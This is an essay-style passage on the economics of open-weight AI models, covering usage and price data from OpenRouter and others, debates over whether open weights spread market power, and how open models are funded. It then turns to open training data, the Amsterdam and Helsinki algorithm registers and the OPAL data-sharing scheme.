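Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many AI models. In 2025, open models did about 90% as well as closed ones on leading tests and cost 87% less, yet they handled about 20% of the tokens and earned 4% of the revenue. Qwen 235B, an open model from Alibaba, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two tests at about a tenth of the price, but developers used GPT-4.1 far more.

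To put a value on this, Nagle and Yue checked, for each closed model in each week of that summer, whether an open model was both cheaper and better on a test. Where one was, they calculated what customers would have saved by switching. The average price would have fallen by about 70%. Extrapolated to the whole market for AI models that businesses rent, the savings would have been $24.8 billion in 2025.

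That figure is calculated as if test scores fully measured quality, so it is better read as the price customers put on everything the tests leave out. Nagle and Yue list possible reasons customers pay more but could not separate them. Some would be good reasons, such as having spent months adapting software to one model or wanting a supplier they can sue. Others are mistakes, such as not having heard of a newer model or believing that a Chinese model hosted in the United States sends data to China.

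They also calculated the reverse case, in which open models disappeared. Users of those models would have had to pay more for closed ones of at least equal quality, but this would have added only 1.0% to 3.5% to total spending on OpenRouter, because developers of closed models also sell cheap versions.

A developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData suggests some of what holds open models back. Developers who use open models get them into real products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. The most common difficulties were the cost of computing (27%), security and legal compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and complex deployment (23%). Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Mozilla makes open-source software and would like open models to succeed, but these results are unfavorable to them. Most of these problems would be harder for a small firm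 without specialists than for a large one.

### Use grew quickly in 2026

Nagle and Yue's main finding is already out of date for buyers of this kind. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled most of the company's tokens by November. Vercel and Databricks, two other companies that route requests to AI models, saw similar growth in open-weight use.

| Service | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
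|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 31% in December 2025, 78% in late November 2026 | Just over 25% in late 2026 |
| Vercel | 11% in April 2026, over 70% in October | 14% in August 2026 |
| Databricks | 7.3% in July 2026, 30.9% in November | Not reported |

The early Vercel figure comes from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. The later Vercel figures come from Vaughan-Nichols (2026), *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, and heise online (2026). The Databricks figures come from Blake (2026), *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*.

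Lower prices alone cannot explain this growth. Closed models already cost about eight times as much per token as open-weight ones in the summer of 2025, and OpenRouter's latest shares imply that they now cost roughly ten times as much. OpenRouter attributes the growth to open-weight models becoming good enough to run AI agents. An agent resends the same instructions and files to the model at every step, so it uses so many tokens that their price matters a lot to its owner. Agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% a year earlier.

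Token shares exaggerate how important open-weight models have become because agents reread so much. Spending is a better measure, and open models' share of spending on OpenRouter has also risen, from about 4% in 2025 to just over a quarter now. Closed models still seem to be used for the most valuable work, a pattern that *State of AI* (2026) found in earlier OpenRouter data.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that they are mostly developers who want that flexibility, and that the data leave out consumer products such as ChatGPT and large companies with negotiated contracts. Databricks serves larger companies, but its figure covers only the models it hosts itself. Across all uses of AI, the share of open-weight models is probably much lower than 78%.

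Open models may benefit even customers who don't use them, if they lead companies selling closed models to cut prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that closed competitors cut prices after each major open release. Over the period it covers, an index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized firms to about five. AI prices were already falling fast, so the timing of the cuts is only modest evidence that open models caused them.

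### Do open weights spread power or only capability?

The case for open weights is that a small firm can start from a model that cost someone else millions of dollars to train. Cursor, for instance, built its coding model on one of Moonshot's. Hosting has become a separate business, and the number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year. A firm that holds the weights can also adapt the model as it likes and keep using it if the developer raises its prices or shuts down.

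David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker (2023) argue in *Open (For Business)* that openness changes less than it seems to. They accept that open AI can let people inspect, reuse and extend a system. But training and running large models still takes computing power that a few companies control, and those companies also control the main ways of reaching customers. Openness can even strengthen them, because developers who learn Google's or Meta's free tools become easier for those companies to hire, and the companies can use outsiders' improvements to the tools. Widder and colleagues add that companies invoke openness to argue against regulation.

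Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the economics of innovation in *Old Moats for New Models*. Knowledge about AI leaks easily, so leading firms cannot rely on secrecy to keep others from using their discoveries. But a newcomer also needs computing power, data and access to customers to make money from that knowledge, and leading firms can protect their position by owning these assets. Azoulay and colleagues therefore expect a few firms to dominate even if good models are widely available.

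Taboga's study offers an indirect test of this view. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in two other Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17% over about two days. Alibaba and Tencent fell by about 1%, although they develop open-weight models too. Both have large businesses through which they can sell AI, whereas Zhipu and MiniMax mainly sell models. Investors apparently thought that a strong new open-weight model threatened other small developers much more than large companies. Taboga does not attribute the falls to Kimi alone, because that week also brought company earnings, a fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

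Moonshot then had so many new customers that it ran out of computing capacity and temporarily stopped accepting subscriptions. This also supports Azoulay and colleagues, because Moonshot had a model close to the best in the world but could not serve everyone who wanted it.

Widder and colleagues seem right about computing power and distribution, but their argument does not show that open weights are unimportant. A bookkeeper choosing between AI tools gains from lower prices and more suppliers, whoever owns the data centres. An open-weight model removes one obstacle for a firm that wants to challenge OpenAI or Google directly, but leaves the more expensive ones. It also does not give that firm the user feedback that closed developers collect. A developer that gives away its weights may learn less from users, because it gets no records from people who run the model elsewhere.

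### Who pays for open models?

Training a leading model is expensive, and if the model is open, anyone can use it without paying its developer. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated developers' incentives from data on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They found that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers must therefore expect later gains, for example from attracting people who build on their models. If they stopped expecting those gains, they could close their next model.

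All the widely used open models in Nagle and Yue's data came from companies, and the strongest came mainly from China. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi thinks Chinese industrial policy probably helps fund the Chinese models, although outsiders cannot tell how much. Artzi adds that if their developers train them on closed models' answers, as some people claim, closed developers are also funding part of the work. This shortcut may be getting harder because, for AI agents, a model's answers matter less than the simulated tasks its developer trained it on, and Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* notes that these tasks are much easier to hide.

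Azoulay and colleagues suggested that the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that used openness against its competitors. Meta looked like that company when it released Llama 3.1 in 2024. But in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba has likewise kept some of its largest Qwen models closed while releasing smaller ones. Mozilla reports that a major American developer, by contrast, returned to open weights in the summer of 2026. In the same weeks, the US government considered banning open models and decided against it.

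A developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded, so existing products would keep working if releases stopped. But the models would age, and a start-up that was three months behind the leaders would be 15 months behind a year later. Price rises are less of a threat. DeepSeek more than doubled some of its prices in August 2026, but other companies can host the same models and undercut it.

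### What open training data add

Someone with only the weights can use and adapt a model but cannot rebuild it or check what it learned from. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. But a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

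Open data sets let a new developer start without collecting all its training data itself. FineWeb, which Hugging Face published in 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text. Such data sets are more valuable now that many websites block web crawlers. They also protect developers if companies stop releasing model weights, because others could use the data to train a replacement.

But developers need more than text. DeepSeek estimated that training the base model behind its R1 system cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, which observers considered remarkably cheap. Data sets copied from the web also contain few records of people using AI and correcting its mistakes. Anyone can download these data sets, so they help leading developers too.

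For that reason, a small community may prefer not to publish its data. A New Zealand broadcaster is building Māori speech models from recordings that community members provided. Its licence keeps the recordings under their control. If the broadcaster published them as open data, a large technology company could use them to offer a competing product.

### Algorithm registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki

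In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki became two of the first cities to launch public registers of the algorithms they use. Helsinki's first entries included chatbots that answer residents' questions. Amsterdam described systems for checking parked cars, sorting complaints about public spaces, and deciding which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate first. Entries describe in plain language what a system is for, what data it uses, how staff supervise it, and whom residents can contact.

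The algorithm registers serve accountability more than competition. Someone whose home was inspected could find out, for example, that software had helped to rank the report against them, but a company that wanted to sell the city a better system would learn little more than what the city already uses.

Officials choose what the registers include. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen (2021) argue in *Dutch Comfort* that the early entries left out the more harmful kinds of system, and that a register can make a city look accountable without giving residents any way to stop a system they object to. A register with legal force and complete coverage would answer part of this criticism.

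### Sending the code to the data

The Open Algorithms project (OPAL) used "open algorithm" in a different sense. Its founders included the telecommunications company Orange, the MIT Media Lab, Imperial College London and the non-profit Data-Pop Alliance. They wanted to let governments use mobile phone records, which show where people are and how they move, without anyone handing over the records.

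Phone records are especially hard to anonymise. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) showed in *Unique in the Crowd* that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of people in the phone records of 1.5 million users. Under OPAL, the records therefore stay on the phone company's own servers:

1. Developers write an algorithm for a particular question, such as how many people are in each district at night, and publish the code.
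2. Experts check the code, and a local committee decides which uses are acceptable.
3. An approved user, such as a statistical office, sends in a query.
4. The system runs the code on the records and returns only totals for groups of people.

OPAL ran pilots in Senegal with Sonatel, a subsidiary of Orange, and in Colombia with Telefónica. Each country's statistical office took part. The project built a test platform and its first algorithms, for measures such as population density, and trained local staff. It also showed that competing phone groups would agree to the same design. There is little published evidence that either pilot changed a government decision or grew into a permanent service.

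OPAL might suit a city that wants to know how people travel but doesn't need data on individual trips. It would have avoided much of the dispute over scooter data in Los Angeles, although a city cannot use district totals to find a scooter blocking the pavement.

This arrangement would help a competitor much less, because a search engine cannot train its ranking system on totals. The rules would have to let the competitor send in a training program and take away the trained model, as in Prüfer's proposal for a trustee. The data holder also runs the computers. Orange and Telefónica had little to lose by helping statistical offices, but Google would have been helping its rivals under the similar arrangement that the European Commission rejected.
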